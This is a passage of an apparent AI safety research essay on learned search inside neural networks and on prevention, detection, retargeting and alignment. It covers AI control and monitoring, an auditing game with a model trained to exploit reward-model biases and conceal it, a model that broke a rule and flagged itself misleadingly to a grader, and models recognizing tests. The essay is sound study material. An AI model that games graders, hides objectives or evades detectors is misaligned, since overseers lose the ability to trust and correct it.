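If the reasoning raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, it provides a third of the possible improvement. The score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. One model had based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on whether blood glucose was high. After training, it still named glucose as the main factor, but it predicted diabetes for about a quarter of patients with normal glucose. The score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

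This is a loss for anyone who relies on the text, but it isn't evidence of hidden search, because answers that had become more random would have the same effect. In one of the exceptions, the reward for relative brevity shortened a model's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

The second measure is whether a reader can tell that a cue added to the question changed the answer. Shortening the reasoning lowered this score less than the first. For cues about a user's own views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original on a scale of 0 to 1, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. For misleading cues in medical questions, the losses were usually 0.1 or less, but the shortest target length lowered the score by more than 0.2 in all three models, and in one of them from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended more on how far training had shortened a model's reasoning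 than on its final length.

*side effects of length penalty in rl*, by Luc Feron and a co-author, found that models acknowledged hints more often after length penalties. The researchers counted reasoning as faithful only if it presented the hint as a reason for the answer. Searching the text for any mention of the hint gave quite different results. Shorter answers were already more faithful, but about 59% of the improvement remained unexplained after the researchers adjusted for this. They could not shorten the reasoning much further without damaging the model's abilities, so their result may not hold for the heavy compression that caused the largest losses in the medical questions.

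The penalty also encouraged shortcuts. The original model checked a 2,500-token text for spelling mistakes word by word and gave the right count 94% of the time. After training with the penalty, its accuracy fell to 84%, and in half of the wrong answers it had checked whole paragraphs at once. Asking it to think step by step brought back the original method. A designer who saw only the shorter reasoning might therefore wrongly conclude that training had removed the model's ability to check word by word.

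Readability tests don't show whether reasoning that disappeared from the text has moved elsewhere in the model. A designer could check by measuring how well the model answers without written reasoning, before and after training with the penalty. If this accuracy rises on new problems, some of the reasoning has probably moved into the activations or the weights.

### Into stored memory

A system that keeps information between episodes can escape a penalty on computation time by spreading its planning over many episodes. If a plan takes 1,000 steps to work out and the system uses it in 500 episodes, the average is only two steps per episode. A limit of 50 steps per episode would not prevent this planning either, because the system could finish it over 20 episodes. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* therefore recommends that developers avoid memory that lasts across episodes.

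This argument is theoretical. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues called networks with such memory completely hypothetical, but many language-model agents now keep notes between sessions. A designer therefore has to count both what an agent reads from earlier sessions and what it computes in the current one.

### Which moves are improvements

| Destination | Usual effect on safety | Main reason | Evidence of the move |
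|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of thumb in the weights | Better, with exceptions | The system compares fewer new options when it runs | Indirect, from small networks |
| Extra moves | Slightly worse | The limit loses its force and the plan stays unreadable | Strong for one Sokoban network |
| Written text | Better | People can read the options before the system acts | Strong where developers train for it |
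| Tools and repeated attempts | Depends on the score | Logs show the options, but more search finds more errors in the score | Built in by developers |
| Activations | Worse | People lose the intermediate steps | Strong for arithmetic, weak for search |
| Stored memory | Worse unless people can read it | One period of planning can serve many episodes | Mainly theoretical |

Moving search from activations into text is the clearest improvement, provided someone reads the text and can stop the system. It helps less if the text leaves out the reasons for a choice. A developer who uses a depth limit to move search into text should be careful about adding a length penalty, which discourages search in text.

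Stored rules of thumb are harder to judge. They have an advantage in unfamiliar situations, where a network that relies on them will often fail clumsily, while a search with a wrong objective may pursue it skilfully. But a time penalty also favours proxies that are quick to compute, and training can build a proxy into a rule as well as into a search. Using stored rules is therefore safest when they replace the search completely and the designer has tested them in situations where the likely proxies and the intended goal would lead to different behaviour.

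### An accounting procedure

To find out whether a restriction removed optimization or moved it, the designer can compare a restricted system with an unrestricted one in four steps:

1. **Match performance.** Train both systems to the same success rate on new problems, with separate figures for the hard ones.
2. **Count computation everywhere.** Record the training compute, the passes through the network over the whole episode, the tokens written in any section, the calls to tools, the number of sampled answers and the information carried over from earlier episodes.
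3. **Close the routes.** Block each route by itself, then in combination with others, and see whether performance falls.
4. **Retrain with the routes closed.** This shows whether training can find another way to do the same work.

Removing routes in combination matters because a system may use one route to make up for the loss of another. Retraining after a removal matters because a network may do badly only because the change is unfamiliar. When the route is text the model writes, the designer should also try replacing the tokens with filler. If performance holds with filler but falls when the tokens are removed, the model was using the extra forward passes, not the content of the text.

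Suppose a looped language model steers a warehouse robot that moves crates to marked places. The model runs its layers nine times for each move and solves 80% of new layouts. The designer limits it to three passes per move or written token and retrains it, and it still solves 80%. These invented figures show what the designer finds on an average layout:

| | Before the limit | After the limit |
|---|---|---|
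| Passes per move | 9 | 3 |
| Moves that advance the task | 30 | 30 |
| Moves spent pacing | 0 | 14 |
| Tokens written | 0 | 60 |
| Notes from earlier layouts | None | One page |
| Total passes | 270 | 312 |

The limit cut the passes per move by two-thirds, but the total rose by about 16%. The robot makes 44 moves instead of 30, which takes 132 passes, and the written tokens take another 180. The total does not even include the work behind the notes. The designer then closes the routes without retraining:

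| Routes closed | New layouts solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Pacing | 77 |
| Text | 72 |
| Notes | 78 |
| Pacing and text | 55 |
| Pacing, text and notes | 50 |

The losses from closing each route separately add up to 13 points, but closing all three together causes a loss of 30 points. Testing the routes only one at a time would have missed more than half of the displacement. The original model used none of these routes, so closing them would not affect it.

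Next, the designer retrains the restricted model with all three routes closed. If its score stays at 50%, 30 points lower than before, the limit has removed some computation that the task needed. If its score returns to 80% after four times as much training, the computation has moved into the weights or into a more efficient search. The designer then has to probe and edit the model's activations to see whether it still forms and compares plans within three passes.

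### What would count as prevention

The designer could reasonably claim to have prevented learned search in this robot if several retrained models each solved about 80% of new layouts with every known route closed, and if the tests that detected search in the original model detected none in these. Extra passes should also improve results little or not at all. Lower total computation would support the claim but not establish it, because an efficient search can take fewer passes than an inefficient set of rules.

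If the models passed the same tests but solved only 50% of layouts, the limit would have prevented search but made the robot much less useful. If they still solved 80% by writing out and comparing plans, the designer could claim only to have moved the search somewhere easier to read.

The claim also depends on the list of routes being complete. To test the audit, the designer could ask a colleague to build a version of the robot that performs search by a route the colleague chooses, then see whether the audit finds it. If the audit misses this deliberate search, it is weak evidence that the restricted models do not search.

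## What a network loses without search

Preventing search may make a system worse at its task, and developers are unlikely to accept a restriction if the loss is large. The clearest estimates come from board games, where researchers can run the same network with and without a tree search around it. These comparisons measure only the effect of removing the search that programmers wrote. A network playing alone may still search internally, and removing that learned search too could weaken its play further.

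### Go with and without the tree search

AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained its final version for about 40 days on 29 million games, then rated it against earlier programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. With five seconds per move, the full system reached 5,185. The network alone, which played the move it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system.

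The network alone was still a strong player, within 100 points of AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 using a tree search and 176 graphics processors. Giving up search would have returned the developers to roughly that level.

The gap may overstate the loss, because the researchers trained the network to support a search, not to play by itself. But like AlphaZero's network, it learned by imitating the search, which usually chose stronger moves than the network did. A network trained without a search to imitate would probably have been weaker.

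### A chess network that learned from an engine

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to store the results of a search in a network. They took 10 million chess games from Lichess and used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, at 50 milliseconds per move. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. Their program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

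The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It cannot have memorized its way there, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament against other programs, which gave these Elo ratings:

| Program | Network's first choice | Each legal move scored once | Full search |
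|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | – | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | – | – | 2711 |

Without any search, AlphaZero lost 693 Elo points and Leela lost 566. Scoring each legal move once recovered 215 of those points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela, although this version also uses a different output of the network. The transformer also relied on a very short search, because ordinary code compared all the legal moves. It finished 412 Elo points below the engine it had learned from, a gap at which it would score about 8.5 points in 100 games against that engine, counting a draw as half a point.

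The transformer's failures show some of what the search had contributed:

- **Won positions:** when several moves all looked certain to win, the program could not tell which was quickest. It had no memory of its previous plan, so it sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or even lost.
- **Repetition:** a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The network saw only the current position, and a check that the researchers added could catch a repetition one move ahead but could not plan to avoid one.
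- **Tactics:** most losses to other programs came from a single blunder that the opponent could punish by calculating ahead.
- **Unfamiliar openings:** a version with 9 million parameters fell from 2054 to 1539 when the pieces started in random positions on the back rank.

To deal with won positions, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever all five had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, so the network's rating of 2895 against people includes some help from Stockfish's search. Against other programs on Lichess, the same network reached only 2299. They suggest that programs may punish its blunders more severely, that people resign lost games earlier, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

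They also varied the number of layers in small networks while keeping the number of parameters the same. Networks with 16 layers solved 81.3% of a set of puzzles, compared with 79.5% for eight layers, 40.5% for four and 54.7% for two. Going from 16 layers to 32 brought no improvement. On this task, a designer could have halved the depth from 16 layers with little loss in performance, but halving it again would have cut the share of puzzles solved by about half.

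### Paying for the search in advance

Stockfish needed about 8,864 days (24 years) of single-processor time to label the training data. Ruoss and colleagues therefore still relied on search, but ran it before training. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by developers of Leela, likewise describes its method as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer.

The network can still save time overall if people use it enough. The transformer took an average of 57 milliseconds to choose a move, while Stockfish took about 1.5 seconds when it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move. The saving per move is roughly the time Stockfish spent labelling each of the 530 million training positions. Ignoring training time and differences in hardware, the network would make up for the labelling time after about 520 million moves.

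*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a newer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without a tree search, but this network also learned from games played using tree search. These results show that a network can play very well without an external search when it runs, but not that it could have learned to do so without one.

### How much training replaces a search

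Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained AlphaZero-style programs with different amounts of computation. On a nine-by-nine board, a program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position examined.

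If the search shrinks by a factor of $k$, the training compute therefore has to grow by a factor of about

$$10^{\log k/\log 15}\approx k^{0.85}.$$

Jones's programs examined 64 positions per move by default. To play equally well while examining only one, they would need about 34 times as much training. If a developer had planned to use one unit of compute for training and one for playing, replacing the search with training would raise the total from two units to about 34. This would save compute only if the searches were going to use more than about 34 times the original training compute.

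This calculation is approximate because it applies one ratio across the whole range. The extra training would also consist largely of games played with a tree search, as in AlphaGo Zero. Jones found that a fixed amount of compute yields predictably less strength as the board gets larger. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similarly regular gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, but these do not establish that the same ratio applies to other games.

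There are also limits to how far training can replace search. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* estimates that tree search lets developers efficiently trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, over a factor of at most about 40 in each. This range suddenly shrinks towards nothing as a program approaches perfect play, so a developer who wants a nearly perfect player may be unable to replace the last part of the search with any reasonable amount of training.

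### Language models with reasoning switched off

For language models, the nearest equivalent is to run the same model with and without written reasoning. DeepSeek did this for the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), with reasoning off, set to high and set to maximum. The table gives the smaller model's scores (V4-Flash) as percentages, taken from NVIDIA's page for the models.

| Test | Reasoning off | High | Maximum |
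|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (HMMT, February 2026) | 40.8 | 91.9 | 94.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 55.2 | 88.4 | 91.6 |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.2 | 87.4 | 88.1 |
| Very hard questions in many subjects (HLE) | 8.1 | 29.4 | 34.8 |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 83.0 | 86.4 | 86.2 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA-Verified) | 23.1 | 28.9 | 34.1 |

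Reasoning more than doubled the mathematics score but added only about three points on MMLU-Pro. On programming, the larger V4-Pro scored 56.8% with reasoning off, barely more than V4-Flash without reasoning and far less than V4-Flash with it.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match the scores of a similar reasoning model. The central estimate is about ten times as much, with a plausible range from no increase to 100 times. In Claude models, roughly half of the gain came from training the model to reason and half from the reasoning it wrote when it ran. If the two effects multiply, each is worth about a factor of three. A developer who switches off only the written reasoning keeps the gain from the training.

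Those estimates rest on early reasoning models and guesses about which models share a base model. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's general capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models without reasoning. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that several changes happened at about the same time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, so written reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

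Results on agent tasks are harder to interpret. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model passed 74.2% of the tasks in Deep-SWE, a software engineering test, at maximum effort. That figure alone does not show how much the reasoning contributed. Even with written reasoning off, an agent can try an action, observe the result and try another, so a fair test of the reasoning's value would also have to control the number of actions.

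All these comparisons measure reasoning in text, not search in a network's activations. They roughly estimate what a developer would lose by forbidding written reasoning, and probably overestimate the loss from removing search alone, since models also use text to calculate and check their work. They do not measure the loss from limiting opaque serial depth, because that design lets the model keep writing. They also do not show what would happen if training removed search from the activations, because a model might still search there when its written reasoning is off.

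### Slower, weaker or narrower

A depth limit that pushes reasoning into text leaves a capable system that people can inspect, but makes it slower. The Claude models that Epoch AI examined wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended reasoning. The developer or customer pays for the extra tokens every time the model runs. A report that takes five minutes instead of 20 seconds may be acceptable, but the same delay would make a model useless for controlling a moving vehicle. Sparse networks are also slower at equal ability, by a much larger factor.

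A time penalty strong enough to stop a network from searching on hard inputs makes it weaker. Approval-based training can also weaken a network if the overseer fails to recognize a good move. More training may recover some of the loss, as in Hex. The developer pays for that training once, so it can make sense for a system that millions of people use but not for one that runs a few times a day. If the developer can't afford enough training to recover the full loss, customers get worse answers.

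Training a network on a narrow task may not change how well it does that task. A weather service loses little if its forecasting model cannot write software, but the developer of a general assistant would lose most of its market if its model were that narrow. A percentage drop on a general benchmark would be a poor measure of the loss in either case.

### When rivals can decline the restriction

Even a modest loss can prevent adoption if customers can buy an unrestricted system elsewhere. Suppose that two developers share a market equally, and each earns 50. A restriction costs its adopter 2 in extra computation. If only one developer adopts it, customers worth 15 move to the other. Each unrestricted system also causes an expected loss of 6 for both developers, because an accident would damage trust in the whole industry. These invented figures give the first developer the following earnings:

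| First developer | Rival adopts | Rival declines |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts | 48 | 27 |
| Declines | 59 | 38 |

The first developer earns 11 more by declining, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both decline and earn 38 each, although each would have earned 48 if both had adopted.

A rule could change this by imposing a penalty of more than 11 for declining. If inspectors caught only one violation in four, the penalty would have to exceed 44. Inspectors can estimate a model's opaque serial depth if they know its design, but they have no reliable general test for learned search, so a rule that limits depth would be easier to enforce than one that bans mesa-optimizers.

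A shared standard would let both developers adopt the restriction at the same time, so neither would lose customers by going first. But each could still gain 11 by secretly breaking the standard, so it would also need inspections. If outsiders bore all the losses from accidents, adopting the restriction together would leave each developer 2 worse off, and neither would have a financial reason to agree.

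Customers could make adoption worthwhile without any rule. A hospital or bank might pay more for a system whose reasoning its staff can check, and a total premium of 12 would be enough in the example. Customers might also be less likely to leave. If those who moved to the unrestricted system were worth less than 4 instead of 15, adopting would be worthwhile whatever the rival did. Restrictions that reduce competitiveness only slightly are therefore much easier to spread, and research that makes the reduction smaller may do as much for adoption as a stricter rule.

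### Where developers already want less computation

Developers sometimes have a commercial reason to restrict computation. Shorter reasoning costs less and gives faster answers, and on many tasks it reduces accuracy only slightly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a setting that lets users trade accuracy for lower cost. In the table for V4-Flash, going from high to maximum effort added about three points in mathematics and programming and nothing on MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI found essentially no benefit from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks it examined. A developer whose customers mostly ask easy questions might limit computation even if it had no concern about safety.

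Like a small ponder cost, this incentive has the least effect on hard problems, where customers are most willing to pay for search. It also favours fast systems whether or not they search, including networks that learn to imitate a slower search, as Ruoss and colleagues' network did.

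## Choosing between prevention, detection, retargeting and alignment

Developers who need a network to search can still try to control the search's objective. They can look for the search or its objective in the trained model (detection), replace the objective inside the network (retargeting), or use training to bring the objective closer to what people want (alignment). All three let the network keep searching, but each depends on knowledge or tools that developers may not have.

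### Finding a planted objective

One way to test detection is to plant an objective in a model and see whether auditors can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in an "auditing game", in which teams investigated a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reuses the model and describes its training. The training began with invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as rewarding chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

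The auditor has to find the motive that connects these habits, which is to do whatever the model believes a reward model will score highly. In earlier versions of the game, auditors' success depended heavily on access to the training data, where they could find the invented study. A real developer's training data might contain no such document.

An auditor can instead look for the motive in the model's activations, using a natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model turns an activation vector $h$ into a short text, and another turns the text back into a vector $\hat h$. Training reduces the error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, so the text has to preserve information about the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with this tool, but without the training data, found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using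 other interpretability tools.

Most audits still failed despite the improvement. The result also depended on which layer the tool read. Its explanations mentioned reward-model bias when it read a layer just before the middle of the network, but only particular habits when it read one two-thirds of the way through. The explanations also contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely more on themes that recur across several tokens. Auditors can check quotations against the original text, but they can't check claims about motives this way.

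The tool has also found behaviour nobody planted. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a flag indicating that it had not. The explanations described the flag as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), their "Jacobian lens" measures an activation's average effect on later outputs across many contexts. The lens could expose an unspoken objective if the model represents it as a concept it can name, but could miss a search whose steps have no names, such as the strengthening and fading of routes in the Sokoban network.

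An auditor can also win the auditing game without learning whether the model searches. The model might use the planted motive to compare possible answers, or the motive might just be a concept linked to dozens of separate habits. To tell these apart, the auditor would still need to probe for plans and edit them.

### Replacing the target of a search

Retargeting would redirect the model's own search toward a goal that people choose. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes finding the model's search procedure and its internal concept for the desired goal, then pointing the search at that concept. The mesa-objective that training had produced would then no longer matter. Developers would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

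The proposal assumes that the model contains a general search. Rohin Shah objected that rules of thumb use computation more efficiently than general search. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations cannot compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare a million, but choosing among those supplies only about 20 of the 332 bits needed to narrow $10^{100}$ plans to one. The other 312 come from the process that generates the million candidates, which training may have tuned to the old goal.

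Wentworth replied that a search can generate its own rules of thumb by dropping constraints from a problem. Ignoring a maze's walls, for example, gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide whatever the destination. He imagined a general procedure that calls itself to solve subproblems, so developers would only need to replace the goal of the outermost call. Shah accepted that a network could learn such a design, but still expected search to play a smaller role than knowledge specific to the training tasks.

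Another commenter argued that if the chess engine Stockfish were asked to maximize its number of pawns instead of winning, its search procedure would still run, but its evaluation rules and tables of solved endgames would be of little use. A specialized model that is retargeted might therefore pursue its new goal much less competently than a model trained for that goal. Defenders of the proposal expect general AI systems to be less specialized than a chess engine, which is plausible but untested.

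The proposal also assumes that the goal is a separate part of the network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tested this on one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese placed near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, including the one from the corner to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network therefore seemed to have at least two goals, whose influence depended on the maze.

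The researchers found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, that marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones from other mazes. At the point where the two routes diverged, this changed the network's most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

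They then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a position of their choice. The network often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure this control across whole mazes, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probability, per step, that the network would take the direct path to the chosen square. On 13-by-13 mazes, the result was 0.647 for an edit to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all 11. At 0.695 per step, the network would complete a ten-step path without a detour only about 2.6% of the time.

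Moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it that the researchers had not found. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were also harder to target, which suggests that the old goal still influenced the network. The experiment shows that part of a goal can be separate enough to edit, but not that the network searches or that an edit can replace all of its goals.

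Developers also have to be able to write the new goal. This was easy in the maze because the channels were laid out like a map. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to writing a goal in words. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's explanations, converted the change into an activation vector, and added it at one token. This made the model much more likely to give an odd number. The edit changed what the model seemed to believe about the reward, not its desire for reward. Wentworth guesses that a goal such as the user's intention would be easier to express in a model's terms than human values, but no comparable experiment has tried either.

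### Shaping the objective during training

Alignment training tries to give the model a good objective from the start. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalizes the misbehavior. This fails if the model misbehaves only on an input that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048 in the earlier example.

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Evan Hubinger develops Paul Christiano's suggestion that the adversary need only describe such inputs. If $\alpha$ is the description, $x$ an input and $M$ the model, the penalty is

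$$P(\alpha(x)\mid\text{deployment})\times P(M\text{ misbehaves on }x\mid\alpha(x),\text{deployment}).$$

Suppose an overseer expects one input in 10,000 to contain the factors, and estimates a 90% chance that the model would misbehave on seeing them. The penalty is the product of the two, 0.00009, or 90 failures per million inputs, even though the testers could not construct any of those inputs.

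The overseer has to estimate the second probability by examining the model, because nobody can run the test. Hubinger therefore considers transparency the central difficulty. An overseer who cannot understand a model should remain uncertain about it and penalize it. But this works only if training can find a model that is both well behaved and transparent enough for the overseer to tell. Hubinger also proposes that the overseer be a person assisted by copies of the model. If the model is already misaligned, its copies may give bad advice, so he suggests using an older version that people still trust.

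Most current alignment training trains on behaviour instead. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. The agents worked on open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters and could train each for about 30 minutes on one GPU. For all ten problems, the model trained with the top-ranked method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

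Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for ideas from human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because they could refine their methods after seeing results, while the human researchers could not. The agents' reported result was also the best of about 150. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The capability check missed these losses because its samples were too small to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

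In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. About 2,400 examples raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already used an automated agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

These results are strong for visible misbehaviour, but they do not show that a mesa-objective changed. The deception benchmarks test whether a model states something it knows to be false under pressure. A deceptively aligned model could learn to pass them for the same reason it behaves well elsewhere in training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also did not test whether the improvements persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which could strengthen a different objective.

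### Conflicts between the responses

| Response | What it needs | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | A task that a network can do well without search | Indirect results from small networks | No matched comparison shows that a restriction removed search |
| Detection | Tools that reveal the search or its objective | Edited plans in Sokoban, and a planted motive found in 12% to 15% of audits | A failed audit says little about whether an objective exists |
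| Retargeting | A general search with a separate goal that people can rewrite | Partial control of one maze network | Nobody has replaced the goal of a general search |
| Alignment | Training cases that separate the intended objective from its proxies | Better behaviour on unseen tests for ten problems | The tests do not measure objectives |

Prevention can make retargeting harder. A penalty on computation favours rules of thumb made for one goal, which may be scattered across the network. If the penalty succeeds completely, there is no search left to retarget. If it succeeds only partly, the network may contain a small search alongside rules that still serve the old goal. Someone trying to prevent search should avoid combining sparse weights with looped layers, but the combination might suit retargeting because it could favour one compact search.

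Alignment and prevention also need different training data. Varied data can clarify the goal, as with the coin in CoinRun, but it can also make search more useful, which works against prevention. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that tests also need variety, since training methods developed against only one benchmark did not generalize.

Training against a detector can also make it unreliable. If developers penalize a model whenever a probe finds a bad objective, training may change the objective or only move it somewhere the probe cannot detect it. Developers should therefore keep at least one detector out of training and use it only for checking. Relaxed adversarial training makes this difficult because its penalty depends on inspecting the model's internals. Hubinger hopes to prevent deception from arising, so that the overseer never has to catch a model that is actively trying to deceive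 it.

### Where the responses help each other

Transparency helps with all four approaches. It lets designers check whether a restriction removed search (prevention), lets auditors inspect the network's internals (detection), shows where a goal is stored (retargeting), and provides the estimates that relaxed adversarial training needs (alignment).

Detection is more useful during training than afterwards. Hubinger suggests inspecting the model at regular intervals and, if a problem appears, searching back through saved versions to find where it began. With 1,024 saved versions, an overseer who halves the range each time would need ten inspections, provided that the problem persists once it appears. The developer could then retrain from just before that point. This is safer than repairing a finished model that may already have learned to conceal its objective.

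Detection can also show which training data to fix. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that, early on, the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led Anthropic's researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Correcting such data is much simpler than editing the representation inside the network.

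### A furnace controller

Take a network that adjusts the fuel and air valves of a glass furnace once a minute, using readings from 30 sensors. Its task is narrow and engineers can simulate it, so prevention is feasible. The designer can train a small, shallow network from scratch, give it only the last few minutes of readings, and put any planning in hand-written code. Retargeting inside the network is unnecessary, because operators enter the desired temperature as an input. The training data should vary that temperature independently of the type of glass, or the network may learn to set the valves according to the glass type and ignore the temperature the operator enters.

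A buyer should ask for the matched comparison described earlier, and for enough trials. Hubinger gives a simple formula for this. If a model behaves acceptably in $n$ independent trials, and every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in the next $m$ decisions is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

The furnace controller makes 525,600 decisions a year. To bring the chance of any unacceptable decision in a year down to 1%, it would need about 52 million trials without a failure. A simulator that runs 1,000 decisions a second could complete them in under 15 hours. But the formula assumes that the trials resemble real use, so a simulator that leaves out worn valves and faulty sensors could give a low estimate that is a poor guide to the real risk.

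If prevention fails, a separate safety system should still cut off the fuel when the furnace gets too hot, whether the bad setting came from a search, a rule of thumb or a broken sensor. As long as the network cannot change the safety system, the remaining risk is mostly wasted fuel and spoiled glass.

### A research assistant

A general research assistant reads papers, writes programs and proposes experiments. Preventing it from searching would remove much of its value, as the drop in performance when written reasoning is switched off suggests. The developer can still restrict where it searches by limiting opaque serial depth and keeping its notes readable. Beyond that, the developer has to rely mainly on alignment training and use detection to check whether it worked. Retargeting is not ready yet, since nobody knows whether such a model has a single search or how to write "help this researcher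 honestly" into its activations.

The developer should show that good behaviour carries over to new tasks, longer conversations and later rounds of training. Tests alone are weak evidence because the model may recognize them. Anthropic found signs that Claude thought it was being tested on 26% of problems in a standard programming test, even where Claude did not say so, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The developer should therefore compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of real use.

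Auditors should measure how often they find hidden objectives by planting several kinds in copies of the assistant. Suppose they initially put the probability that the real assistant has a hidden objective at 10%, and their method finds planted ones 15% of the time with no false alarms. One clean audit would lower that probability only to 8.6%. Ten would lower it to about 2% if the audits' errors were independent, but audits with the same tool will probably miss the same things. At current success rates, a clean audit cannot justify giving the assistant much more freedom.

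If alignment fails and the audit misses it, the developer has to rely on controls outside the model, such as limiting the assistant's access to computers and money, requiring a person to approve experiments, and keeping a way to shut it down. These controls can stop many harmful actions, but they do little about bad advice. An assistant needs no special permissions to steer its users away from certain experiments or to report some results less carefully than others, and researchers would have to repeat some of the work themselves to notice.
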